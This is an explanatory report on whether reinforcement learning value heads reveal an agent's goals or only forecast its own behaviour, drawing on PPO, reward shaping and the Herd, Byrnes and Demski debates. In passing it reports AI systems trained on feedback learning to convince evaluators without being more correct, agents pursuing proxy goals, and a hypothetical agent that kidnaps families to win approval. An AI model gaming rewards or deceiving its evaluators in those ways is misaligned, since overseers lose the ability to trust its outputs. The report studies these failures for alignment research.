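# On-policy value estimates as forecasts of an agent's own behavior rather than its goal

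## What a value estimate is and how an agent learns it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward, which is very often zero. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in the future. Many such agents are neural networks with two outputs. One output selects the next action, and the other, the value head, produces the value estimate, a single number that scores how good the current situation is.

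The value head interests people who want to know an agent's goals, because a neural network contains no readable list of them. The value head's output rises in some situations and falls in others, much as a record of likes and dislikes would. Whether it is such a record depends on the target it is trained to match.

### Rewards, returns and values

In a hypothetical platform game, an agent stands to the left of a spinning saw, with a coin on the far side. Touching either the saw or the coin ends the round. The only reward is 10, for touching the coin.

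A state is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the agent, saw and coin. An action is a move the agent can make, such as jumping. The policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. It is usually a neural network and usually outputs probabilities, so the same agent in front of the same saw may jump on one attempt and run on the next. In the standard formulation, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey of the field, the reward comes from the environment and the agent does not set it.

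The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more for every step of delay. In the survey's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so taking longer slightly reduces its value. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the game stops at the next step. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent that plays a coin-collecting game much like this one, used a discount of 0.999, which makes a coin worth 10 count for about 9 when it is a hundred steps away. The arithmetic below ignores discounting, which would change the numbers slightly but not the argument.

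A return belongs to one playthrough. A value is an average over many. Suppose the agent has two ways past the saw: jumping over it works nine times in ten, and running under it works four times in ten. Once past, the agent always reaches the coin. Suppose also that the current policy has not yet learned which is better, and jumps half the time and runs the other half. Then 65% of rounds end at the coin, and the average return from the spot in front of the saw is 6.5. This is the on-policy value of that state:

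V^π(s) = the expected return, starting in state s and choosing every action by π

*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes the value function as a prediction of the discounted future reward for an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π.

The action value fixes the first move and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q^π(s, a) = the expected return, starting in s, taking action a, and choosing every later action by π

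Jumping has an action value of 9 and running has an action value of 4. Subtracting the state's value gives the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

So jumping has an advantage of +2.5 and running has an advantage of −2.5. Advantages always average to zero over the policy's own choices. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as comparing an action with the policy's "default behavior".

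Last comes the optimal value:

V*(s) = the largest V^π(s) that any policy π could achieve

V* is the value of taking the best action at every step. The best policy here always jumps, so V* in front of the saw is 9. V^π averages over the available actions in the proportions in which this agent picks them, and it is 2.5 lower there entirely because the agent sometimes runs. Past the saw, where the agent makes no mistakes, both equal 10.

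Learning methods differ in which policy's values they estimate. Q-learning, which learns action values directly, estimates the values of the optimal policy, even when a worse policy gathered the data. The value heads in this report estimate V^π, the value of the agent's own policy π. We write the network's estimate as V̂(s) to distinguish it from the true value V^π(s), because the estimate can be wrong.

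### How an actor-critic agent learns

An actor-critic method trains a policy, called the actor, alongside a critic that estimates value. The value head is the critic's output. The idea goes back to 1983, when, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Barto and colleagues used such a system to balance a pole. The actor and critic often share one network with a separate output for each, though some designs use separate networks.

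A critic lets the actor learn from how an outcome compares with what usually happens from that state. Without a critic, an agent could still learn by strengthening whatever actions came before a high return, but single returns are noisy. An agent that runs under the saw and isn't hit collects 10, as much as an agent that jumps, so a method that uses only that round's return will strengthen running. Luck averages out only over a great many rounds.

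Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used method of this type. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a loop that alternates between playing and updating. First, several copies of the current policy play the game for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm records each state, action and reward.

The critic then learns from the record. *Actor-Critic Methods*, a series of course notes by Liu, sets out the simplest version, in which the training target for each state is the return that followed it and the algorithm reduces the squared difference between estimate and target. In front of the saw, the targets are all 10s and 0s. Their average gives the smallest squared error, so V̂ settles near 6.5. The procedure fits a curve to the results of the agent's own play, and no step in it rates how attractive the state is.

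Waiting for the end of every round is slow, and the returns are noisy here too. A common alternative builds the target from one real step plus the critic's own estimate for the state that comes next. The gap between that target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state. The TD error works as a measure of surprise. If the agent clears the saw, no reward has arrived yet, but the estimate has gone from 6.5 to 10, and δ is +3.5. If the agent hits the saw, the round is over, nothing more can arrive, and δ is −6.5. When the agent later touches the coin, it receives 10 where the estimate was already 10, and δ is zero. With an accurate critic, then, the one event in the game that pays is also one that causes no surprise.

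The TD error trains the critic, by nudging V̂(s) toward the target, and it also trains the actor. Nine jumps in ten give a TD error of +3.5 and the tenth gives −6.5, so the average is +2.5, which is the advantage of jumping. For running, the average is −2.5. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues prove that, in general, if the critic is exactly right, the average TD error for an action equals that action's advantage. Their method, which PPO adopts, blends TD errors over many steps. A setting called λ controls how much the blend relies on the critic's estimate after a single step rather than on the full observed return. Relying more on the critic reduces noise but lets more of its errors into the result.

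So the actor changes according to how far outcomes exceed or fall short of the critic's estimate. Actions with positive estimated advantage become more probable, and those with negative estimated advantage become less probable. PPO adds a limit on this change by comparing each action's new probability with its old one. Once the ratio has moved by more than a set margin, typically 20%, in the direction that improves the training objective, moving it further brings no additional improvement. For an agent that jumps half the time, one batch of experience therefore gives no incentive to raise that probability much beyond 60%. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behavior gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

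Then PPO discards the batch and the agent plays again with its altered policy, which changes the critic's target. If the agent now jumps nine times in ten, the true on-policy value in front of the saw is 8.5, and the critic has to raise its estimate from 6.5, although neither the saw nor the coin's reward of 10 has changed. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* make the general point that the target depends on the agent's behavior. A slow critic can lag behind, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* recommends letting it learn faster than the actor.

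The usual training objective weights the critic's error in each state by how much time the agent spends there, so the critic is most accurate in states the agent visits often. In a state unlike any in training, V̂ is an extrapolation, which matters for any attempt to read it from outside the agent.

The level of a value estimate also matters less than one might think, and interpreting it requires knowing which reward it counts. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues describe reward shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters states that an arbitrary score Φ rates highly and subtracts reward when it leaves them. The extra reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the value of every state by Φ(s) and leaves every advantage unchanged. If Φ equals V^π, the new value is zero in every state. An agent whose accurate critic outputs zero everywhere could thus have the same policy, and the same advantages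 for updating it, as an agent whose critic outputs 6.5 before the saw and 10 after.

### Three things called a goal

People use "goal" in at least three senses when they discuss value heads, and their arguments go wrong when they switch from one sense to another.

The training reward is the signal the algorithm gives the agent, which here is 10 for touching the coin. The designers' intention is the result they hoped for, presumably an agent that fetches coins. The behavioral goal is the objective that best explains what the policy does, including in situations that did not occur in training. An observer infers this goal from the agent's behavior, and it does not have to correspond to anything in the code.

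Designers can write a reward that doesn't match what they intend, a problem usually called goal misspecification or specification gaming. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning*, a soccer agent that earns reward for touching the ball might learn to tap it repeatedly and never try to win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a case in which training on feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

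Goal misgeneralization is a different trouble, and it can arise even when the reward is right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define it as a failure in which a system competently pursues an undesired goal that served it well in training and serves it badly in new situations. In plain words, the agent keeps its skills and uses them for the wrong thing. Suppose that in every training level the coin lay at the far right. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" then earned identical reward, and nothing in training favored one over the other. Reaching the right-hand end is what researchers call a proxy goal: it coincided with the training reward during training and can separate from it later. Move the coin to a side ledge, and an agent that has learned the proxy will clear the saw neatly and run straight past the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022),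 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed roughly this in an agent they trained with PPO on a game named CoinRun. (They use "intended objective" for the training reward itself, which is harmless in CoinRun, where the reward and the designers' wishes agree.)

In a capability failure, an agent in an unfamiliar level stops acting competently towards any goal. It may jump into the saw or get stuck against a wall. This looks different on screen from goal misgeneralization, but both can produce zero reward, so the score alone cannot distinguish them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores its agents on the proxy goal, which is not used in training. An agent that earns little true reward but scores well on the proxy goal has kept its abilities.

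Langosco and colleagues propose a more formal test, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be. It assigned 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and failed when it was off that route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, which is partly why a shortcut using the value head would be so useful.

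But inferring an agent's goal from its value head mixes two senses of "goal". Training fits the value head to the training reward earned by whatever policy the agent had at the time, while the person reading it usually wants to learn the behavioral goal. Suppose the agent has just cleared the saw in a level where the coin has moved, and the value head outputs 9.8. That high value could mean that the agent wants to be in this state or that it expects reward from here.

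## The view that the value head shows what an agent wants

A high value estimate for a state can mean both that an agent expects reward from that state and that it wants to be in it. Some agents choose what to do by comparing the value estimates of the outcomes they could bring about. In these agents, the estimate plays the role that desire plays in a person, even though it was trained to predict reward.

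### Human values as critic outputs

In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd, who has built computational models of the brain, suggests that "values" may mean nearly the same thing in humans as in reinforcement learning, where they are estimates of discounted future reward. On this account, someone who values freedom has a critic in the brain that produces a high output for the concept of freedom.

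Herd's best evidence comes from animals. If a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet, the mouse's dopamine system starts responding to the light and stops responding to the pellet. Similarly, the TD error in the saw game occurs when the agent clears the saw, not when it touches the coin. When the light predicts food only half the time, the mouse's response to the light is roughly half as large. Evidence about humans is thinner. Brain scans show activity consistent with dopamine release when people receive money or social rewards. Herd extrapolates from this to abstract ideas, but he acknowledges that no direct data show how the critic system handles them.

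That is a long extrapolation, and more experiments of this kind would not be enough to justify it, because dopamine in these studies tracks surprise, a learning signal. The results support an actor-critic account of how animals learn, but they do not show whether a person choosing between two jobs compares critic outputs, as Herd's proposal requires. He argues that people do, because they seldom think a plan through to its material payoff. They look a few steps ahead and judge the position they would reach, as a chess player does, and this requires some estimate of how good intermediate positions are.

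If Herd is right, and engineers build AI along similar lines, the critic would be what he calls a handle for alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue what its designers intend. He imagines a component that outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the system will pursue whatever it is currently thinking about. Engineers could prompt the system to think about human flourishing and then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic. This would be far more direct than rewarding good behavior and guessing at the motives behind it.

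Herd says the handle would not settle what to ask for, decode the concepts that feed the critic, or keep the system's values from shifting later. His follow-up, *the alignment stability problem*, addresses the shifting values. His scheme also requires an explicit representation of the system's current goals, which he notes the systems of the time lacked.

If merely thinking of freedom scored highly, a system could keep its critic's output high by daydreaming and never act. Herd answers that a critic can learn to tell idle imagining from a plan that will actually produce the result, because daydreaming goes unrewarded and the critic lowers its estimates for it. One commenter on the post doubted this, arguing that a critic open to any concept is too easy to short-circuit. Even if Herd is right, the critic's output becomes harder to interpret, because the same concept could score high as part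 of a plan and low as part of a fantasy. An observer would learn little from the score without knowing which the system was considering.

### An agent that plans by its values

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects advanced AI to resemble the brain in important ways, describes the clearest mechanism for this view. The agent in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) has a world-model, which predicts the results of a course of action, and a value function, which scores the prediction. A planner searches for plans that score well, and the agent carries out the best one found. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning because the agent learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it.

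The value function in this design scores concepts in the agent's world-model. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football because they have a concept of it, but nobody can like a pattern they have never conceived of, even one they would find rewarding if they came across it. Conversely, people can like the idea that the universe is infinite, although no reward signal in the brain measures its size.

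In a companion piece, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes such a system as an agent that starts with no desires and a demon that watches the reward signal and edits the agent's desires to match it. If the agent has 10 points of desire for a scenario that turns out to bring a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire. The demon doesn't understand the world or what the desires mean, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about when the surprise arrived.

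Those rules can credit the wrong thing. Byrnes cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date, took them for love and later learned she was coming down with the flu. Rewards are also ambiguous, because a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying can produce identical records in training. The agent then makes plans to bring about whatever the value function has learned from this process, right or wrong.

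This view matters for goal misgeneralization. Suppose a planning agent is in the level where the coin has moved to a side ledge. Its world-model predicts two reachable outcomes, touching the coin on the ledge and standing at the right-hand wall. Training has left its value function scoring the wall at 9 and the coin on the ledge at 4, so the agent will run to the wall. Anyone who read those two scores before the agent moved could have predicted this and learned that it had acquired the proxy goal.

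A value function might even reveal desires that no behavior has yet shown. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes observes that he wants to visit Paris and never has. The desire is a real feature of his brain that could one day affect what he does, but an observer who studies only his behavior can't detect it until he makes the trip. By "desire" he means a working part of the mechanism that makes decisions, which is different from the behavioral goal.

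The same post describes learning as a process that sculpts desires to fit the future reward of a possible plan more and more closely. Byrnes thinks the sculpting can stop too soon, leaving the agent with desires that training should have corrected, which is how he characterizes goal misgeneralization. He thinks it can also continue too long, so that the desires fit the errors in the reward as well. For example, an agent whose reward includes human approval might learn to get approval by kidnapping the families of the people who give it.

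One response would be to insert a desire by hand, similar to what Herd proposes. Engineers would find the concept of human flourishing in the AI's world-model, edit the critic to make that concept extremely desirable, and restrict later updates so that no other desire could rival it. Byrnes proposed a similar plan in 2023 and has since become more pessimistic about it. Concepts such as flourishing are loose bundles of associations, which shift as the AI learns more. People judge whether a strange future counts as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, which the AI would lack. A very high value on "human flourishing" would therefore accurately show what the AI wants today but would not reliably predict what it will later accept as flourishing.

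Present-day readings can also mislead. Byrnes expects the demon's edits to leave desires that are partly incoherent, so that the same plan scores high when the agent thinks about it one way and low when it thinks about it another way. On his account, someone who goes to the gym after not wanting to exercise has found a way of thinking about exercise that made it appealing. A researcher who measured the value of exercise before that change would have predicted that the person would not go.

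### The estimate has to choose the action

This case depends entirely on the value estimate helping to choose the action at the moment of acting. The estimate does this by design in Byrnes's agent, but not in an agent trained with PPO, the actor-critic method described earlier.

A PPO agent does not use the value head's output to select actions, although the value head may compute a value during play. One can delete the value head after training and the agent will play exactly as before.

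Herd's handle works on the planning agent's behavior but not on the PPO agent's, as editing the scores shows. In the level with the coin on the ledge, swapping the two scores gives the coin 9 and the wall 4. The planning agent now heads for the ledge, because the edit has changed which plan scores highest. A PPO agent that runs to the wall still runs there after the same swap in its value head. The edit can affect its behavior only if training resumes, through the TD errors that update the actor, and by then the rewards the agent collects will also be pulling the critic back toward an accurate forecast.

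A defender of the view can reply that the critic shaped the PPO actor during training, so the actor's habits should still reflect what the critic once rated highly. That may well be true, but researchers would have to check it for each agent, and this claim about training is much weaker than the claim that the value estimate drives the agent's choices. A PPO network might also have learned to plan internally. Byrnes notes that in model-free methods such as PPO, which have no built-in world-model, foresighted planning may or may not emerge, and its goal may or may not match the reward. If planning does emerge in a standard PPO agent, it happens in the layers that feed the actor. The value head's output does not feed back into those layers, so any internal scoring of plans could differ from the value head's estimate.

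Herd does not mention this difference when he supports his view by citing the AlphaZero family and OpenAI Five together as leading agents that use critic heads. AlphaZero, which plays board games, chooses a move by searching ahead and using its value estimates of the positions it finds. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, with PPO, and it does not use its critic's estimates to choose actions.

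The condition can also hold for only some of an agent's actions. Byrnes thinks people both plan and act from habit, and Herd agrees that when someone acts from habit, the critic may be involved only after the action, if at all. In such an agent, a value reading would be good evidence about deliberate choices but weaker evidence about habitual ones.

### Reward, value and the top of the slide

Even if the agent does choose by its value estimates, it is still unclear what kind of quantity those estimates are. Byrnes had to clarify this in the comments under *My AGI Threat Model*, where a reader, evidently Abram Demski, objected to his claim that the value function will differ from the reward function. The reader refers to the "learning normativity" research agenda as his own, and the series *Pointing at Normativity* lists that agenda under Demski's name.

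Byrnes had presented the difference between the reward function and the value function as a failure of alignment inside the agent, noting among other things that they take different inputs. Demski replied that the two aren't meant to be equal, since the reward function covers a single moment and the value function covers everything still to come. The right test of a value function is whether it solves the equation that links each state's value to the reward there and the value of the states that follow.

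His example was a playground slide. Suppose the reward is for being high up. Someone at the top of a slide is collecting a high reward at that instant, yet the value of being there is very low, because they will soon be at the bottom. Some invented numbers make the gap concrete. Let the reward each second equal the height in meters, with a discount factor of 0.9. A slider who passes through heights of 3, 2 and 1 and then stays on the ground has a value at the top of

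3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 5.61

Sitting on a one-meter wall forever has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The top of the slide gives three times as much immediate reward, but its value is only a little more than half as large.

An agent that plans by value will correctly choose the wall over the slide. A person reading its value estimates could predict that choice and still wrongly conclude from it that the agent dislikes heights, even though height is the only thing that earns reward.

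Byrnes answered that he had been vague about what the value function was supposed to judge. At one extreme, the planner imagines a long course of action with all its consequences, and the value function scores all of it. In that case, he said, the value function should ideally become in effect a copy of the reward function. At the other extreme, the agent imagines nothing in advance, and the value function scores the present state or action. It then resembles "expected upcoming reward assuming the current policy", which is the on-policy value that PPO's critic estimates. He thinks the brain does both. For example, a person at first puts on their shoes because they imagine eating candy in ten minutes. After enough trips to the candy store, putting on the shoes feels worthwhile even when they don't imagine the candy.

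Demski did not accept the first half of this. Even for a complete imagined future, the reward function returns a series of numbers, while the value function returns a total. That total should also include whatever comes after the imagined part ends, such as the crash after the candy. And if the agent could consult the reward function directly, it could add up the rewards in each imagined future and would not need a separate value function.

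Byrnes conceded the point about terminology. He agreed that he should have written about the sum of rewards and said he had been wrong to switch carelessly between the two ideas. He promised to change the post, which now compares the value function with the "(sum of the) reward function".

He still held the claim that matters most for this view, which is that a real agent has to rank imagined futures by its current value function. It can't consult the reward function about the future, because the reward may depend on things that are hard to predict, such as whether a person will be pleased. The value function therefore serves as a messier version of a utility function, the score that a rational agent's choices maximize. The reward function acts more like an outside influence that occasionally changes the value function. An agent of this kind need not want reward as such. It might come to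 want reward if its value function happened to rate the reward signal highly, but the design doesn't make that inevitable.

Demski then offered a reading that both could accept, on which value is expected utility in the Jeffrey-Bolker sense. This is a version of decision theory, named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that assigns a desirability to any event the agent can describe. The desirability of an event is the average desirability of the ways it could come about, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each of them is. For two ways A and B that exclude each other:

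value(A or B) = [P(A) × value(A) + P(B) × value(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An ordinary, fully trained value function is then a special case, covering events of the form "I end up in this situation". In the wider theory, other events can have values too, which fits Byrnes's idea that an agent can have desires about any concept in its world-model.

The formula makes it reasonable to call a value estimate a measure of desirability, but that desirability depends partly on how the agent expects to behave. When the agent faces the saw and jumps half the time and runs the other half, the formula gives the same 6.5 as before. The figure would rise if the agent expected to jump more often.

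The two men also differed over how accurate a value function has to be. Demski wanted estimates that are never catastrophically wrong. Byrnes suggested that an AI could do nothing whenever its best plan scored below zero. Its value function could then be a strange approximation of what its designers intended and still be safe, provided every catastrophic plan got a negative score. Byrnes was treating the value function purely as a set of motives and judging it by the plans it blocks.

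### Heroin

A commenter on Herd's post objected to identifying preferences with a critic. They said that heroin would strongly excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. They argued that the critic governs how the actor learns, but that this doesn't mean the whole system plans or acts with any preference for whatever would excite the critic.

Herd answered that the critic does control the decision to stay away from heroin. When he considers taking it, he also considers a life of stealing and scrounging for the next dose, and his critic assigns that a very negative value. If someone never thought of the later consequences, the critic's forecast of a wonderful experience would determine the choice.

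The commenter was unconvinced. They held that they had learned to avoid heroin through the critic's past activity, and that this avoidance now generalizes in a way that contradicts how the critic would respond if they tried the drug. Anyone who studied their reward circuitry in isolation would conclude that they valued heroin, because the information that they don't is stored in the actor.

Part of this dispute comes from conflating reward and value. The commenter's example moves from the reward system to the critic, but a critic is a learned estimate, and in someone who has never taken heroin it has not learned from the reward that heroin would bring. Byrnes separates the two in his 2025 post, where he explains that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. Smoking might bring high reward, and his desires would then change, but he has never smoked, so they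 haven't. In his version, the example shows that reward is a bad guide to what someone wants, but the learned value function could still be a good one.

The commenter's other point still holds after the correction. Some of what an agent has learned about what to pursue and avoid may be only in the actor. Herd thought the information would be in both the actor and the critic, with the critic probably updating faster. He agreed that the actor controls much of behavior, but said that it does so as the critic trained it to, and that "the critic is in charge, minus generalization errors".

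That exception may be small for a person thinking through the consequences of a drug, but it is much larger for a PPO agent, which never checks its actions against the critic while it plays. When such an agent runs past the coin to the right-hand wall, the behavior to be explained is itself a generalization error in the actor.

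## The view that the value head forecasts the agent's own behavior

On the second view of value estimates, a PPO agent's value head only forecasts how much training reward the current policy will go on to collect. That forecast depends on what is rewarded in training and on the agent's skill, habits and surroundings. Very different combinations of these factors can produce the same number, so a reader who treats high values as likes and low values as dislikes will sometimes conclude that the agent dislikes a situation when it is just bad at handling it.

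### Visits times reward

A standard identity shows where each ingredient enters. Let M^π(s, x) be the number of times an agent that starts in s and follows π can expect to arrive in state x, with each arrival counting for less by a factor γ per step of delay. Let R(x) be the training reward for arriving in x. Then

V^π(s) = Σₓ M^π(s, x) × R(x)

where the sum runs over all states. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, call M^π the successor representation. The training reward appears only in R, and the policy appears only in M^π.

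The environment is in M^π too. One step of play takes the agent from s to s′ with probability

T^π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

where T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to s′. Chaining such steps together gives the expected visits:

M^π = T^π + γ(T^π)² + γ²(T^π)³ + …

A clumsier policy and a faster saw can have the same effect on T^π, and therefore on the value.

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate the effect of the policy with a small grid world in which every square gives a reward of -0.1 except the goal, which gives 1. An agent that moves at random can expect 0.16 discounted visits to one square on the shortest route to the goal, while an agent with the best policy can expect 0.66. The agent with the best policy never visits squares off that route. The same starting square has a different value for each agent because they go to different places.

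The coin game makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose the saw now turns slowly enough for a good agent to pass it 95% of the time, after which the agent always reaches the coin. A second agent has trained on the same reward for less time and passes the saw only half the time. Elsewhere in the level is a gem worth 5, with nothing in the way, which either agent is certain to get. Without discounting, the values are:

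| What lies ahead | Expected visits | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin behind the saw, skilled agent | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Coin behind the saw, unskilled agent | 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| Gem in the open, either agent | 1.00 | 5 | 5 |

The value head could therefore output 5 for a valuable coin that the agent often fails to reach or for a less valuable gem that it always gets.

Comparing two states for one agent does not remove the problem, because the agent's skill varies between states. Early in training, an agent that passes the saw 40% of the time has a value of 4 on the path to the coin and 5 on the path to the gem. After practice, the value on the coin path is 9.5 and the value on the gem path is still 5. Someone who read these values as preferences would report that the agent used to prefer gems and now prefers coins, when it only got better at jumping.

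A defender of the first view could correctly reply that the coin was the worse prospect for the clumsy agent, and that a planner choosing by value would have been right to take the gem. This fits the Jeffrey-Bolker reading on which Byrnes and Demski could agree. But someone who wants to know the agent's goal usually wants to know what it would do if circumstances changed. If the saw were removed, the same planner would go for the coin once its estimates were updated.

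How much an agent's habits affect its value estimates depends on the discount factor γ, which an engineer picks before training. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an agent always runs into a corner and back before heading for the coin, which adds ten steps. The delay multiplies the value by 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so a state that would otherwise have a value of 8 has a value of 4.8, even though the agent still gets the coin every time. With a γ of 0.999, the setting in the coin-collecting agent described earlier, the same detour lowers the value by only about 1%.

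The value head outputs a single total of the agent's expected visits, weighted by the designers' reward. The full list of expected visits would reveal a good deal about what the agent pursues, but the value head does not output it.

### The agent's own slips

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows that a value can include the effect of the agent's own random mistakes. The agent crosses a grid from a start square at one end of the bottom row to a goal square at the other end. The squares between them are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting. The shortest safe route runs along the edge of the cliff.

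Two learning algorithms play on this grid. Both estimate action values, take the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time, and move at random the other 10% so that they keep exploring. After each move, both adjust the estimate for that move toward a target, and the target is the only difference between them:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all next actions a′)

SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

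Q-learning's estimates approach the values for an agent that never moves at random. By those estimates the best route is along the edge, so the agent walks there, and occasionally a random move sends it over the edge.

SARSA's target includes the random moves. There are four directions, so a random move goes toward the cliff a quarter of the time, and an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step. The expected penalty from falling is 2.5 per step, which is more than the penalty for the step itself, even before counting the walk back from the start. This lowers SARSA's estimates for the edge, and the agent learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. While learning, it collects more reward than the Q-learning agent, although Q-learning estimates the optimal values better.

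Both agents face the same cliff and the same rewards. SARSA's values along the edge are low because the agent moves at random one time in ten and can fall off the cliff. If an experimenter gradually reduces the randomness to zero, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy, and SARSA's values for the edge rise even though the cliff has not changed.

SARSA also shows that an estimate can forecast the agent's behavior and still be used to choose its actions. Its low values correctly predict that the agent will stay away from the edge, so they meet the condition the first view depends on, but they are a poor guide to what the agent would do if it took fewer random steps. A PPO critic averages over its agent's random choices in the same way.

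### What the values cannot give back

If a value is visits times reward, one might hope to work backward to the reward. Reward shaping is the first obstacle. Over a whole playthrough, the shaping rewards described earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) per step, have a simple discounted sum:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it. If Φ is zero once the round is over, only the starting state's score is left, so the agent's choices don't affect the total. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) include this condition on Φ in their definition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. This doesn't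 change the ordering of policies or the ranking of actions in each state.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy. They also proved a converse, that any change to the reward other than such shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy look best, unless the designers know more about the environment.

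Shaping can even reverse the order of two states' values. The agent from the original saw game gets past the saw 65% of the time. If Φ is 8 on the ground past the saw and 0 everywhere else, clearing the saw now gives a reward of 8, and touching the coin gives 10 − 8 = 2. The value past the saw is then 2, while the value in front of it is still 0.65 × (8 + 2) = 6.5.

When the agent clears the saw, the value now falls from 6.5 to 2, whereas before it rose from 6.5 to 10. The TD error for clearing the saw is 8 + 2 − 6.5 = +3.5, the same as before, and the advantage of jumping is still +2.5. With an accurate critic, the actor gets the same training signal in both games. Yet a reader who interpreted values as preferences would conclude that the first agent wants to reach the far side of the saw and the second wants to stay where it is.

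Someone who knows Φ can subtract it, but that person already knows how the designers wrote the reward, and the correction would help recover only the training reward.

A more direct method is to invert the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the value of the states that follow:

V^π(s) = r^π(s) + γE[V^π(s′)]

Here r^π(s) is the average reward for the next step when the agent follows its policy, and E averages over the states it might reach. Rearranging gives

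r^π(s) = V^π(s) − γE[V^π(s′)]

This works when the values are exact and the distribution over next states is known. In the unshaped saw game, the result in front of the saw is 6.5 − 0.65 × 10 = 0, and the result for the step onto the coin is 10 − 0 = 10. The calculation recovers the training reward, which the designers had already written down.

The inversion recovers only an average reward, and only along the policy's own path. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 2 for running under the saw. While the agent still jumps half the time and runs half the time, its value in front of the saw is 5.5 and the average value of what follows is 6.5, so the inversion gives 5.5 − 6.5 = −1. This is the average of the rewards for jumping (0) and running (−2), and it matches neither. Once the agent has learned always to jump, its value and the average value of what follows are both 9, so the inversion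 gives 0. The penalty is still in the game's code, but it no longer affects the values because the agent no longer runs under the saw. Skalse and colleagues prove that ambiguity of this kind passes on to anything computed from the ambiguous quantity, so no other analysis of the same state values would recover the penalty.

Action values contain more information about rewards than state values do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that, for a fixed policy, the operation that turns rewards into action values is invertible, so action values and the environment's dynamics together determine a separate reward for each action. They determine only the average reward, so a step that gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise looks the same as one that always gives 5. A standard PPO critic outputs state values, not action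 values.

Even with better data, on-policy values can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behavior in training. Suppose two agents are trained with the coin always at the far right, and one goes for the coin while the other goes for the right-hand end. On the training levels they make exactly the same moves, so they visit the same states and have the same on-policy values. An accurate critic therefore outputs the same values for both agents in every training state. Inverting those values gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin in both cases, which fully recovers the training reward but doesn't show which goal the agent has.

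Researchers who use Bellman inversion to infer goals start from behavior. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues look for a reward that would explain an expert's recorded behavior. They first train a model of how the probability of the expert's action changes as the action changes slightly. If the expert is close to optimal in a particular sense, those changes match the changes in the expert's action values. This determines the action values only up to an unknown offset for each state, similar to the one shaping introduces, so they estimate the offset separately. They then subtract the discounted next value from the action value to obtain a reward. The evidence about the expert's goal comes from what the expert did and the assumption that the expert was good at pursuing it.

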